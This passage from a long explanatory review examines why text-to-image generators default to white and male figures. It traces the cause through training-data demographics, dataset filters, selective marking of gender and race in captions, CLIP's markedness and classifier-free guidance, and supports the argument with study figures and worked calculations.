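Men make up about 42% of the labelled people and women 35%, with the rest mixed or unclear. Among people with a clear gender label, about 55% are men. White people make up about 28% of the labelled people, roughly four times the share of Black people, the next largest group. More than half have no clear race label, and white people make up at least 56% of the rest. Girrbach and colleagues think the true share is even higher, because their classifier marked white people as "unclear" more often than others.

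Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (2023) found larger imbalances in an earlier study, *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, which used human labels. Crowdworkers labelled 35,347 people in Conceptual Captions, a collection of 3.3 million web images, and marked 63.6% as men and 62.5% as white. The study covered only people who appeared fairly large in photographs, which probably left fewer unclear cases. Girrbach and colleagues ran their own classifiers on CC12M, a web collection of 12 million image-text pairs, and found a make-up similar to LAION-400M's, with somewhat more white people.

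A generator that copied these overall shares would draw a slight majority of men and perhaps 60% white people. But in the commercial systems Balestri tested, 96% of faces were labelled white, and 99% of the people in GPT Image 1.5's pictures of "a human being" were men. Girrbach and colleagues write that the male majority explains why the text encoder CLIP treats men as the default, but a majority of six men to five women seems too small to explain that alone. A generator's picture of a doctor should depend more on who appears in images captioned "doctor" than on who appears in the whole collection.

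### Testing whether the data predicts the output

Girrbach and colleagues tested this dependence for gender. They started with 3,710 words for social roles and traits, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner". For each word, they found every caption in LAION-400M that contained it, kept the images that showed only men or only women, and calculated the share that showed women. They excluded words with fewer than 100 occurrences because these were too rare for a reliable estimate.

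The researchers then prompted two 2022 models, Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4, with "A picture of a" followed by each word, adding "person" after adjectives. They aimed for 100 usable pictures per word from each model, or 742,000 in total. A usable picture showed exactly one person whom a vision-language model could label male or female. They then fitted a straight line relating the share of women in the data for each word to the share in the model's output.

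The correlation was 0.80 for both models, with an R² of 0.64 for one and 0.63 for the other. If yᵢ is the share of women that the model drew for word i, ŷᵢ the share that the line predicts and ȳ the average over all words, then

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)².

An R² of 0.64 means the data accounts for 64% of the variance between words, which is good evidence that words that accompany women in the captions also produce women in the pictures.

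The paper summarises this by saying that the data predicts 60–70% of the models' gender bias, but the prediction for a single word can still be far off. With an R² of 0.64, the typical error is 0.6 times the spread between words, so if the share of women varied between words with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the prediction would typically miss by 18 points. R² is also unaffected by a shift that is equal for all words, so a model that drew 20 percentage points fewer women than appear in the data for every word would still have an R² of 1.

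Stable Diffusion seems to depart systematically from its training data. Girrbach and colleagues think the relationship between the gender balance in the data and in the generated images is S-shaped, with the model pushing moderate imbalances towards all men or all women. Many words that mostly accompany women in the data still produced mostly men. This looks like bias amplification, although a curve improved the fit over a straight line by only one to three percentage points.

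Some of the unexplained variance comes from the method. The counts came from LAION-400M, but the two models trained on parts of LAION-5B, a later and larger collection that the researchers expected to be similar. A caption can also contain "sailor" without describing the person in the picture. The researchers ran a similar test on CLIP models trained on LAION-400M itself, measuring whether each word was closer to pictures of women or of men. R² was between 0.57 and 0.71, depending on which pictures they used, so simple counts left a good deal unexplained even with the right training data. The researchers suspect that a word can pick up a gender indirectly, from other words that often appear beside it.

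The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who were not white. If a word occurs in 100 usable captions and a group makes up 2% of the people, about two of the images would show someone from that group, but by chance it could easily be none or four. The study can't show whether training data explains the white default, which is the more consistent of the two defaults in current audits.

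### The topics that accompany each group

Training images also show what people do and where they are. Girrbach and colleagues had a vision-language model write a description of each labelled person, and used sparse autoencoders, a method for finding recurring patterns in data, to match the descriptions to about 2,400 topics. They scored the link between a group i and a topic t by pointwise mutual information:

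PMI(i, t) = log [P(i, t) / (P(i) P(t))].

The score is zero when the group and the topic occur together as often as chance would predict, and positive when they occur together more often. The researchers took the 20 highest-scoring topics for each group and condensed them by hand into five. The table shows the first four.

| Group | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black | basketball, football, assault/injury, championships | sports/gymnastics, consumer confidence, poverty/hunger, skin/beauty |
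| East Asian | anime/comics, video games, martial arts, Chinese culture | anime/comics, Chinese culture, school/languages, Asian car brands |
| Latino | bull and horse riding, luxury cars, enduro, soccer/rugby | enduro, Lamborghini, culture, nutrition |
| Middle Eastern | Islam, weapons, military, public service | Islam, data protection, hardware modding, archaeology |
| South Asian | kabaddi, cricket, Indian religions, Bollywood | Indian religions, kabaddi, traditional music, Bollywood |
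| Southeast Asian | Buddhism, sepak takraw, martial arts, meat/seafood | culture, sepak takraw, fruit/vegetables, markets |
| White | men's health, ice hockey, ageing, auto racing | beauty pageants, pregnancy, BMX freestyle, flowers |

Religion and regional sports such as kabaddi (a South Asian contact sport) and sepak takraw (a Southeast Asian game played over a net with the feet) dominate several rows. White people are associated with ageing, pregnancy and flowers, topics that could concern anyone. Girrbach and colleagues take this as confirmation that white people are the default in LAION-400M.

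The pattern is suggestive, but part of it follows from how PMI is calculated. A group's PMI with any topic cannot exceed −log P(i), where P(i) is the group's share of the people. With natural logarithms, the maximum is about 1.2 for a group that makes up 30% of the people and 3.9 for one that makes up 2%. The highest score for white men is 0.62, compared with 2.10 for South Asian men and kabaddi. A gap in that direction would appear even if white people had equally distinctive topics. Ice hockey is also about as regional as cricket. The full lists are messier than the condensed ones. The two highest-scoring topics for Black women are "curriculum" and "curling", and the researchers had to discard "java (programming language)" for Southeast Asians because it referred to the island of Java.

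Girrbach and colleagues searched the original captions for 63 words related to crime, such as "thief" and "arrest". Among the images with matching captions, the share of Middle Eastern people was 206% above its usual level, the share of Black people was 51% above and the share of men was 57% above. The shares of white and East Asian people were both 22% below. These figures don't show how often captions call someone a criminal, because a caption with "arrest" may describe a police officer or a protester. But a model trained on these images and captions still learns to associate the word with the people pictured.

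### How filters change who is left

The creators of LAION-400M used CLIP to score how well each image matched its caption, and discarded pairs that scored below a threshold. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) examined the same method on 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool, another web collection, keeping the 30% with the highest scores. Among about 11,000 images with a single face, there were 42.1% more men than women before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards, so men's share rose from about 59% to 62%.

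Although White people were the largest group before and after filtering, the filter removed images of them at a higher rate than images of Latino or Black people, and it removed images of Asian people at the highest rate. It also removed images of women over 20 at a higher rate than images of men of the same age, and images of boys at a higher rate than images of girls. Captions with words such as "gay" or "transgender" failed more often than captions that named other identities. Captions containing "person" were more likely to pass when they also contained a word for men than a word for women, so the filter may strengthen the link between "person" and men.

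These differences in pass rates don't prove that CLIP penalises a group as such. Hong and colleagues point out that pictures of one group may come from websites with better alt text.

Filters that remove sexual and violent content from training data can also disproportionately remove women. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, a technical post from 2022, compares two versions of an earlier generator, GLIDE, one trained on unfiltered data and one on filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version drew more men than women, and the filtered version drew almost only men. The filters had reduced the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suspected that the data showed women in more sexualised contexts and that the filter's classifiers might also be biased. It repeated both explanations in its 2023 *DALL·E 3 System Card*.

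If the two words had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would have fallen from 50% to 48% of their combined total. That change seems too small to explain why the CEOs in generated images went from mostly male to almost always male. The filters may have removed particular kinds of pictures of women, or the model may have exaggerated the change, but OpenAI published no count for CEOs that would show which happened.

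OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. Its own example begins with equal numbers of cats and dogs. A filter removes half the cats and three quarters of the dogs, leaving two cats for every dog, and counting each dog twice restores the balance. For real images, OpenAI trained a classifier to estimate whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered set, and used

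weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image).

An image with an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered set gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. These weights brought the frequencies of "man" and "woman" to within about 1% of their original levels. The method doesn't require a list of groups to protect. But it only restores the balance of the unfiltered data, and the model trained on that data already drew mostly men for "a ceo".

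The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, the filter that Taylor and colleagues studied, favours images whose captions mention women. It estimates how much people would like an image on a scale from 1 to 10, and Stability AI trained the first versions of Stable Diffusion on a dataset selected with it. Of about 1.2 billion images that score at least 4.5, only about 625,000 reach 6.5, a common cut-off for high quality. Taylor and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI) to measure how strongly words in the captions were associated with passing that cut-off. Among the identity terms they tested, "woman" and "women" had the highest PMI. Images whose captions mentioned men, LGBTQ+ people, Jews or Muslims passed less often than chance would predict. Among the images that passed, 102 had captions containing "gay" or "gays", and none had captions containing "nonbinary".

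A small and unusual group of people supplied the ratings behind the predictor. About 60% of the rated images came from an English-language photography contest site, whose members had voted on them. Most of the others were AI-generated pictures rated by 294 enthusiasts, 50 of whom gave 87.4% of the ratings. LAION's founder used his own taste to decide how to combine the sources.

Taylor and colleagues see a male gaze in the result. Photographic style may also contribute, since they describe the predictor as closer to a measure of photorealism than of beauty. The title of a 2026 audit of four such scorers, *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, also suggests that image fidelity matters. The two explanations could both be true. In the sample that Garcia and colleagues labelled, 42.8% of women were posing, compared with 21% of men, and contest photographers tend to reward posed portraits.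 Alvero and colleagues also list filtering as a possible reason why generated faces are so attractive, but they could not separate its effect from that of preference tuning.

The captions are a poor guide to how the aesthetic filter affects images of different races. Captions that mentioned Asian or African people passed more often than those that mentioned Europeans or Caucasians, but Taylor and colleagues warn that writers may leave whiteness unmentioned because it is unmarked. The word "white" doesn't help much either, because the captions with "white" and "black" that Hong and colleagues read overwhelmingly described clothes.

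The effects of successive filters multiply. Suppose a collection starts with equal numbers of men and women, and a CLIP filter keeps 28% of the men and 25% of the women, as in one of Hong and colleagues' estimates. If a content filter then makes the cuts that OpenAI reported, women make up about 45% of the people left. A strict aesthetic filter could reverse the imbalance. Two developers who start from the same web pages can therefore train on different mixtures of people, which may be one reason Gemini and GPT Image 1.5 have opposite gender defaults. Neither Google nor OpenAI has published the figures needed to check this.

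### Where the pictures come from

When a prompt doesn't specify a place, the setting a model fills in also comes partly from its training data. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) matched images of 20 common things, such as houses and flags, from three large collections to countries. They used a language model to pick out place names in the English captions, look them up in a geographical database and choose the most likely country. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the images matched to a country, all of Africa for 3.8% and South America for 1.8%. The number of images from a country correlated strongly with its GDP (0.82).

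Part of the imbalance exists before anyone builds a dataset. *Flickr Africa* (2023) found 18 times as many images with location tags for Switzerland as for Sierra Leone on the photo-sharing site Flickr, although the two countries have similar populations. The regions represented also vary with caption language, and South America's share rose to 26.4% in LAION's Spanish captions. CLIP filtering then raises the share of English captions. In Hong and colleagues' sample, 48% of English captions passed the filter, compared with 30% of all captions.

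Girrbach and colleagues counted only country names and adjectives such as "French" in LAION-400M, and their ranking differed from that of Basu and colleagues. China came first with 1.78 million images, ahead of France and the United States, and the United Kingdom was eleventh. Basu and colleagues also counted towns and regions, which probably explains much of the difference. Someone who captions a picture of Brooklyn or Leeds for English-speaking readers has little reason to add the country. If so, captions tend to leave out the country for the places closest to the default, and a generator would learn to draw an American street when the prompt says only "a street".

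Both counts leave out images whose captions name no place, so the origin of those images is unknown. Basu and colleagues also found that countries with more images did not necessarily have more varied ones. This suggests that a small number of training pictures may not be enough to explain the predicted lack of variety in how generators portray marked groups. The evidence is indirect because it concerns things like houses and flags, not people. The researchers also used Stable Diffusion 1.3, a 2022 model, to generate pictures of the same things for particular countries. The pictures looked realistic but covered much less of the variety found in real photographs.

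## Which groups get named in training captions

People who caption pictures of mechanics choose whether to mention gender. If they mention it more often for women than for men, women will make up a smaller share of the pictures captioned only "mechanic" than of all the pictures of mechanics in the collection. This habit of mentioning a person's group more often when it is unexpected is called selective marking. It matters because a user who types "a mechanic" also leaves gender unmarked, so the model's output probably depends mainly on what it learned from unmarked captions.

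### How people describe people

Crowd workers wrote five descriptions for each of the more than 30,000 photographs in Flickr30K, a dataset for training captioning software. In *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset*, van Miltenburg (2016) sorted the 697 pictures whose descriptions contained "baby" and found 504 white babies, 66 Asian babies and 36 Black babies. At least one worker mentioned race or skin colour in five of the pictures of white babies (1%), three of Asian babies (5%) and four of Black babies (11%). These counts come from a search for phrases such as "Asian baby", which would have missed other wordings. They are small, but chance would rarely produce a gap as large as 5 in 504 for white babies versus 7 in 102 for Asian and Black babies combined.

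The human captions in COCO, another widely used collection, show the same pattern. *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) estimated that writers used racial terms for 0.54% of the people who appeared Black and 0.03% of those who appeared white, an 18-fold difference. More than a quarter of the captions that called someone white also mentioned a person of another race.

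The habit also appears in Dutch and German. *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen, 2017) compared Dutch, German and English descriptions of the same 1,014 photographs. Dutch and German workers called someone white only to contrast them with another person in the picture, and English-speaking workers did so without such a contrast only five times. But the default seems to depend on who is describing. The paper cites a photograph of a woman whom English-speaking workers called Asian and Chinese workers called middle-aged, and a project in which Japanese workers so often described COCO's mostly Western scenes as "foreign" that the organisers changed the instructions.

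In everyday photographs, a kilt or a dancer's costume may prompt an ethnic label whatever the describer's default is. *How Do We Talk About Other People?* (Otterbacher, Barlas and colleagues, 2019) avoided this problem by using 597 portraits of people in the same grey T-shirt, with neutral expressions and a white background. Workers in the United States and India gave ten labels for each portrait. The table shows how often at least one label referred to race, ethnicity, nationality or religion.

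| Person in the portrait | US workers | Workers in India |
|---|---|---|
| Asian woman | 62% | 62% |
| Asian man | 58% | 51% |
| Black man | 42% | 44% |
| Black woman | 40% | 35% |
| White man | 39% | 29% |
| Latina woman | 39% | 29% |
| Latino man | 31% | 31% |
| White woman | 28% | 30% |

Asian faces clearly received the most racial labels. The difference between Black and white faces was much smaller, and among US workers it almost disappeared for men. Workers in India also labelled white faces less often than Asian or Black ones. White people are a small minority in India, so this fits poorly with the idea that people leave out whatever is common around them. The workers may have had a Western audience in mind.

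US workers mentioned race in their first label for 15% of Asian men and 5% of white men, a ratio of three to one. After ten labels, the ratio had fallen to about 1.5 to one. People who have to keep writing eventually mention the expected traits too, so selective marking may be most uneven in short captions.

Gender works differently because "man" and "woman" are the ordinary English words for an adult. US workers mentioned gender in 64% to 81% of their descriptions, depending on the group. But when a caption writer uses a job title instead of "man" or "woman", the writer has to add the gender on purpose.

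### Apparent amplification in Stable Diffusion

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar studied captions with job titles in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023). They tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, both from 2022, so the results are dated, but few other studies have compared a generator's output so closely with its training captions.

The researchers chose 62 occupations, including mechanic, chief executive, nurse and dietitian. For each one, they sampled 500 images with the job title in their captions from the models' training data. They also had each model generate 500 pictures for each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of a mechanic" and "A photo of a mechanic at work". CLIP classified the faces as male or female, and in a sample of 200 images its labels matched the majority view of seven human raters 98% of the time.

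If G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in the training images, the amplification for an occupation is

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|.

A positive score means the output is further from an even split than the training data. If women make up 25% of the training images for a job and 10% of the generated ones, the training images are 25 points from an even split and the generated ones are 40, so A is 15 points. Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored an average of 12.57 points across the occupations and prompts, which looks like considerable amplification.

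The prompts deliberately left out gender, but 59.5% of the training captions included it, through a word such as "female", a pronoun or a first name. Captions gave the gender of 68% of female mechanics but 30% of male ones. Explicit mentions that someone was female were more common in occupations where women were rarer, although the correlation was moderate (−0.46). Seshadri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with training captions that were more like the prompts.

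| Training captions in the comparison | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random captions with the job title | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| Those that don't give gender | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| The 500 closest to the prompt in wording | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Closest in wording, without gender | 4.35 | 3.59 |

How closely a caption matches the prompt matters because a job title can mean different things. Randomly chosen captions containing "president" described, among others, the head of a local business association and the head of cricket's governing body in India. The generated presidents looked like heads of state, often American ones, and so did the people in the images whose captions were closest to the prompt.

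In a final test, the researchers used the training captions as prompts. Amplification fell to 0.68 points overall and 2.05 for captions that didn't mention gender. When a caption specified gender, the generated person matched it 98.4% of the time. This supports the idea that an unmarked prompt draws mainly on unmarked captions. The model had evidently learned to follow words such as "female", so it may learn much more from an image captioned "female mechanic" about that phrase than about "mechanic" alone.

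The results vary widely between prompts, which the averages don't show. With the closest captions and no stated gender, Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 for "A portrait photo of". Only the second score was distinguishable from zero. For the portrait prompt, the captions account for only about half of the original 17.57 points.

### How uneven naming changes the odds

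A short calculation shows how much selective marking can do. Take N training images of people in one job, and let p be the share that show group A, with the rest showing group B. If captions name the group for a fraction *a* of the images of A and a fraction *b* of the images of B, the unmarked captions accompany N × p × (1 − *a*) images of A and N × (1 − p) × (1 − *b*) images of B. Dividing the first by the second gives

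odds among unmarked captions = odds in all images × (1 − *a*) / (1 − *b*),

where the odds are the number of people from group A for each person from group B, and *a* and *b* are the two marking rates. If the rates are equal, the last factor is 1 and nothing changes, however often writers name the groups.

If 20% of 1,000 mechanics in the training images were women, then at the marking rates for mechanics, captions would give the gender of 136 of the 200 women and 240 of the 800 men. The other 64 women and 560 men would have unmarked captions. Women would therefore make up about 10% of the 624 people with unmarked captions, half their share of the images, and 36% of the people whose captions give gender.

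Seshadri and colleagues open their paper with similar figures for engineers. Women make up 25% of the engineers in the training images, 40% of those whose captions give gender, and 10% of those whose captions don't. These figures are consistent only if half the captions give gender, which implies marking rates of 80% for women and 40% for men. The rule then gives odds of 1/3 × 0.2/0.6, or 1/9, which is 10% women. This match checks only the arithmetic, because the marking rates come from the same figures. The paper's detailed results allow a more useful comparison. They put the overall share of women at 20.6% instead of 25%. If the 40% and 10% are right, the implied marking rates are 69% for women and 27% for men, very close to those for mechanics.

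The generated pictures are often more skewed than the rule predicts. Women made up 17.6% of the mechanics in the actual training sample, so about 9% of the mechanics with unmarked captions should be women. Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew women in less than 2% of its pictures for three of the prompts, but in 35.3% for "A photo of a mechanic at work". For engineers, only one of the eight combinations of model and prompt produced close to 10% women, and the other seven produced between 0% and 2.6%. Selective marking can explain a large shift towards an all-male default, but other causes must also contribute, possibly including guidance during sampling.

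Selective marking is a harder explanation to support for supervisors. Women made up 65.2% of the supervisors in the training images but at most 18.3% of those that Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated for any prompt. If captions gave the gender of 30% of male supervisors, they would have to give it for about 92% of female ones to explain this gap. The average amplification scores exclude occupations like this, where the majority gender in the training data differed from that in the output.

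Selective marking might also help explain the S-shaped relationship that Girrbach and colleagues suspected between the gender balance in LAION-400M and in Stable Diffusion's pictures. Their counts included images whose captions stated the person's gender. If writers single out women in jobs where women are rare, the images with unmarked captions should show even fewer women than those counts suggest. The same would happen to men in jobs where men are rare, so Stable Diffusion's pictures would exaggerate moderate imbalances in both directions.

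For race, Zhao and colleagues found an 18-fold difference between groups in how often COCO's writers named it, but the rates were only 0.54% and 0.03%. The rule therefore gives a factor of (1 − 0.0054)/(1 − 0.0003), or 0.995, so leaving out every caption with a racial term would hardly change the racial mix. The 18-fold difference has little effect because so few captions would be removed from either group.

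Web captions may name race much more often than COCO's do, but none of these studies measured the rate for each group. The rate for non-white people would have to be very high to explain the white default in current systems by itself. Suppose that 60% of the people in a training set are white, roughly the share in LAION-400M among people with a clear label. Balestri's audit found white people in 96% of pictures. For the people with unmarked captions to be 96% white too, caption writers would have to name the race of about 94% of non-white people and never name it for white people. Selective marking is therefore a much better explanation for the default gender of occupations than for the white default.

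### Whether this excuses the skew

If Stable Diffusion largely copies its unmarked captions, one could argue that it has little bias of its own, in the sense that training did little to exaggerate what the matching captions contained. But a user who asks for an engineer may still get only men, and Seshadri and colleagues acknowledge that merely preserving a bias may be undesirable.

Jakobson's two readings of an unmarked word help explain how a model can match the usage in its captions and still misinterpret a prompt. A user who types "a mechanic" normally means any mechanic, which is the general reading. A caption writer who would have added "female" for a woman is using "mechanic" in something closer to the specific reading, a mechanic of the expected kind. The model learns the caption writer's usage and applies it to the user's prompt.

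The explanation also affects which remedies are likely to work. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 mechanics are women, and a developer adds 200 more pictures of women, all captioned "female mechanic". Women's share of the images rises from 20% to 33%, but the unmarked captions still accompany 64 women and 560 men. If the output for an unmarked prompt depends only on unmarked captions, women's share of that output stays at 10%. Rewriting the original captions to mention gender equally often for women and men would raise it to 20% without adding any pictures.

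Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting captions to resemble the prompts people really use, but they did not train a model on rewritten captions. They only changed which captions they compared the existing model with. Their results fit the idea that unmarked captions set the default, but testing it directly would require training two models on the same images with different captions.

### Machine-written captions

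Developers now commonly replace alt text with fuller descriptions generated by a vision-language model, because alt text is often short or says little about the picture. The effect on selective marking depends on how often the new captions specify gender. If they never do, or do so equally often for women and men, the images with unmarked captions will have the same gender balance as the full set. If they always specify gender, no unmarked captions remain, and the image model has to learn what "a mechanic" looks like from captions about male and female mechanics. In that case, keeping some of the original alt text could bring the old skew back, because most of the unmarked captions would come from it.

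Older captioning models rarely used racial terms. Zhao and colleagues tested six models trained on COCO, and five produced no racial descriptors. The sixth used racial or cultural terms for 14 images, and the human captions for 10 of those images contained no such terms. It described people watching a horse and carriage in one image as "indians".

Newer models use racial terms more freely, but apparently more for some groups than for others. For *VisBias*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) collected 700 photographs of people in seven occupations, balanced by gender and across five racial groups. They had six systems, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Midjourney, describe each photograph 16 times, then looked for words that were unusually common in the descriptions of one group. They report that "Black" and "Asian" were prominent in descriptions of Black and Asian people, while "White" appeared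 far less often in descriptions of white people.

Some systems in that summary differed greatly. The most distinctive words for Asian people included "asian" in four of the six systems, but GPT-4o and LLaVA 1.6 had no racial term among their top words for either Asian or Black people. The photographs of each group also showed different things. The distinctive words for white people included "wig" and "barrister", which probably come from pictures of British lawyers. *VisBias* is therefore evidence that some captioning models, all from 2024 or earlier, mark groups selectively, but it does not measure how often.

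*Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) used parallel images to reduce differences in content. Words strongly associated with the images of Black people included "ethnicity", "heritage" and "multicultural". A caption with words like these can mark someone's race without naming the group, and a simple search for "Black" or "African" would miss it.

In all six systems in *VisBias*, words such as "she" and "woman" were among the most distinctive for women, and "he" and "man" among the most distinctive for men, so captioning models evidently mention gender for both. But the test picks out words whose use differs between groups, so it would give much the same result whether a model mentioned gender in 90% of captions for both sexes or in 90% for women and 60% for men. By the rule above, the first pattern would leave the odds unchanged, while the second would cut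 women's odds among unmarked captions to a quarter.

Longer captions can also reveal gender without stating it. *From Descriptive Richness to Bias* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2024) compared COCO's human captions with three sets of captions that language models had expanded. The expanded captions gave the wrong gender in 1.4% to 3.2% of cases. In the two most detailed sets, a classifier could also guess a person's gender considerably more accurately than from the human captions. The researchers conclude that more descriptive captions bring more gender bias. The comparison somewhat favours the human captions, because they serve as the reference and so have an error rate of zero by definition. The longest machine captions also averaged 166 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 11 for the human captions, which gives a classifier far more text to use.

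Even so, the finding complicates the idea of an unmarked caption. A description of a doctor with a necklace and a long ponytail doesn't state a gender, but it poorly matches the prompt "a doctor". Hirota and colleagues also trained a captioning model on each set, and gender bias increased on most of their measures. They did not test image generators or count how often the captions mentioned gender for each sex.

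Girrbach and colleagues used InternVL3, a vision-language model, to describe the people in LAION-400M. Every description comes with a gender label, so anyone with access to both could calculate how often the model writes "person" for men and for women. The paper shows only four examples, too few to establish a pattern. Two call the subject "a woman" and the other two say only "a person", one of them about someone in a white thobe, a robe that men wear in the Gulf states. A full count would give the marking rates for men and women directly for one recent captioning model, though not for the ones that Google or OpenAI use.

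## How the text encoder, sampling and preference tuning narrow the result

Captions shape the text encoder as well as the image model. CLIP, the encoder in early versions of Stable Diffusion, learned from 400 million web images and their accompanying text. If people left some groups unnamed in that text, CLIP's embeddings should reflect those omissions.

### Faces that CLIP leaves unmarked

CLIP has one part that converts an image into a list of numbers and another that converts a text into a list of the same length. Training moves the list for an image closer to the list for its own caption and further from the lists for other captions. CLIP scores the match between an image and a text by the cosine of the angle between their lists, the measure Bailey and colleagues used for words. To label an image, a user scores it against several texts and picks the text with the highest score.

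Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, applied this to FairFace, a set of face photographs that crowdworkers had labelled by race, gender and age. They counted a face as unmarked if the caption "a photo of a person" scored higher than all seven captions that named a racial group. By this measure, 47.9% of white faces and just under 17% of Middle Eastern faces were unmarked. The rate was 5% or less for Black, Latino, East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian faces. The plain caption also scored higher than both gender captions for 26.7% of men and 15.2% of women, and higher than every age caption for more than half of people in their thirties but only 6.7% of people over 70.

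In *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* (2024), Hausladen, Knott and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same version of CLIP on three sets of faces. FairFace and UTKFace contain photographs, and CausalFace contains computer-generated faces that vary in race and gender but not in pose, lighting or expression. The paper's "markedness" score is the percentage of faces that the plain caption matches better, so a high score means the group is unmarked in the usual sense.

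| Faces | CausalFace | FairFace | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 51.2% | 54.1% | 32.6% |
| Black | 1.0% | 3.9% | 2.9% |
| Asian | under 0.1% | 3.9% | 4.1% |
| Men | 2.9% | 0.0% | 20.8% |
| Women | 6.6% | 0.0% | 11.6% |

The race result holds in all three sets. Since it also appears in CausalFace, differences in pose or lighting between the photographs are unlikely to explain it. The gender result is much weaker. Men were less marked than women in only one set, and in FairFace the plain caption never scored highest for either sex. Wolfe and Caliskan had used photographs from the same collection, so the difference between their result and this one must come from the wording of the captions, the selection of faces or the scoring.

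Neither test shows that the words "a person" lead to a white face. Both start with a face and rank captions, whereas a generator starts with a caption and produces a face. The plain caption may rank highest for white faces because people rarely write "a photo of a white person". Hausladen and colleagues also measured how closely each group in CausalFace matched the plain caption, which is nearer to the generator's task. Asian women matched it best and Black men worst. If closeness to the caption set the default, a generator would draw Asian women for "a person", which current generators don't do. Stable Diffusion uses only the text half of CLIP, and its image model learns separately what to draw for each list of numbers the text half produces.

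A companion paper from 2022, *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI*, came closer to testing generation. The same two researchers gave portraits of real people and the text "an American person" to an image generator that used CLIP's scores to alter the portraits. It lightened the skin of people from every racial group. The result links "American" to whiteness in pictures as well as in labels, but later generators don't use CLIP's scores in this way.

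CLIP's lists also vary less for some groups than for others, which is relevant to the prediction that generators portray marked groups more narrowly. Wolfe and Caliskan calculated the average cosine between the lists for pairs of faces in each group, where a higher value means that the lists are more similar. The average was 0.573 for white people and 0.626 for Indian people, and 0.566 for men and 0.592 for women. But when they split the faces by race, gender and age, Black men in their twenties, thirties and fifties were among the ten most varied of 126 groups.

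### How guidance changes the odds

At each step of generation, a diffusion model estimates the noise in the unfinished picture x. With guidance, it makes one estimate using the prompt and another using an empty prompt (∅), then exaggerates the difference:

guided estimate = ε(x, ∅) + s × [ε(x, prompt) − ε(x, ∅)].

At s = 1 the empty prompt cancels out and there is no guidance. Higher values mean stronger guidance.

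This formula aims for pictures with probabilities proportional to p(x | prompt)^s × p(x | ∅)^(1−s). To see the effect on groups, suppose that adding the prompt multiplies the probability of every picture of a woman by one factor and of every picture of a man by another. Adding up the pictures in each group then gives

odds after guidance = (odds given the prompt)^s × (odds without a prompt)^(1−s).

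Say a model without guidance draws 20% women for some occupation and 45% women with no prompt. The odds of a woman are 0.25 with the occupation prompt and 0.82 without it. With s = 2, the odds after guidance are 0.25² / 0.82, or 0.076, which is about 7% women.

Guidance therefore exaggerates the difference the prompt makes. If the model drew 45% women both with and without the prompt, the share would stay at 45% at any strength. Guidance can also reverse a majority. If 55% of the figures are women with the prompt and 63% without it, guidance at s = 2 lowers the share to 47%.

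At normal settings the calculation greatly overstates the effect. At Stable Diffusion 1.5's default strength of 7.5, the first example would yield one woman in about 9,000 pictures, but Seshadri and colleagues found average amplification of only about 12 percentage points in that model. One likely reason is that no single factor applies to a whole group. Some pictures of women fit the word "engineer" as well as any picture of a man, and guidance makes those more likely too. The formula also assumes that the guided steps produce the intended distribution, which they only approximate in practice.

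In *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that the intended distribution keeps its group odds at every guidance strength if fit to the prompt varies by the same amount among pictures of women as among pictures of men. They also measured what happens when the variation differs, by prompting three generators for the face of someone in each of 33 occupations at five guidance strengths.

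In a FLUX.2 model, changing the strength between 1 and 5 moved the share of women by an average of 15.9 percentage points per occupation. A comparable measure for race, across four groups, was 20.2 points in Stable Diffusion 3. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, tested at strengths from 2.5 to 12.5, the share of women at each occupation's most skewed setting was on average 32.5 points from an even split. The simple formula would put most occupations close to 50 points from an even split. Most of the change happened at low strengths, so slightly lowering a high setting probably adds little variety.

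In FLUX.2, stronger guidance increased the majority gender's share for 96.2% of prompts about jobs that mostly men do in the United States, but for only 39.6% of prompts about jobs that mostly women do. In Stable Diffusion 3, the figures were 75.0% and 70.8%. Kim and colleagues attribute this difference to the empty prompt. In FLUX.2, guidance did not change the share of women when it was about 63%, which by the formula above should be the share that the model draws with no prompt. Guidance therefore shifts a job with 55% women towards men, as in the earlier example.

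They tested this explanation by shifting the empty prompt towards "male". The balance point moved from 63% to 50%, and the asymmetry in amplification fell by almost half. This is good evidence that the empty prompt contributes to the male skew. It may also help explain why Girrbach and colleagues found so many words that appear with women in the data but produce pictures of men, though that study tested older models.

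An audit at one guidance strength can therefore miss part of a model's skew. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) proposes estimating the shares at other strengths from a simplified model of the generation process, which takes less computation than repeating every audit at every setting.

### When and where a trait becomes fixed

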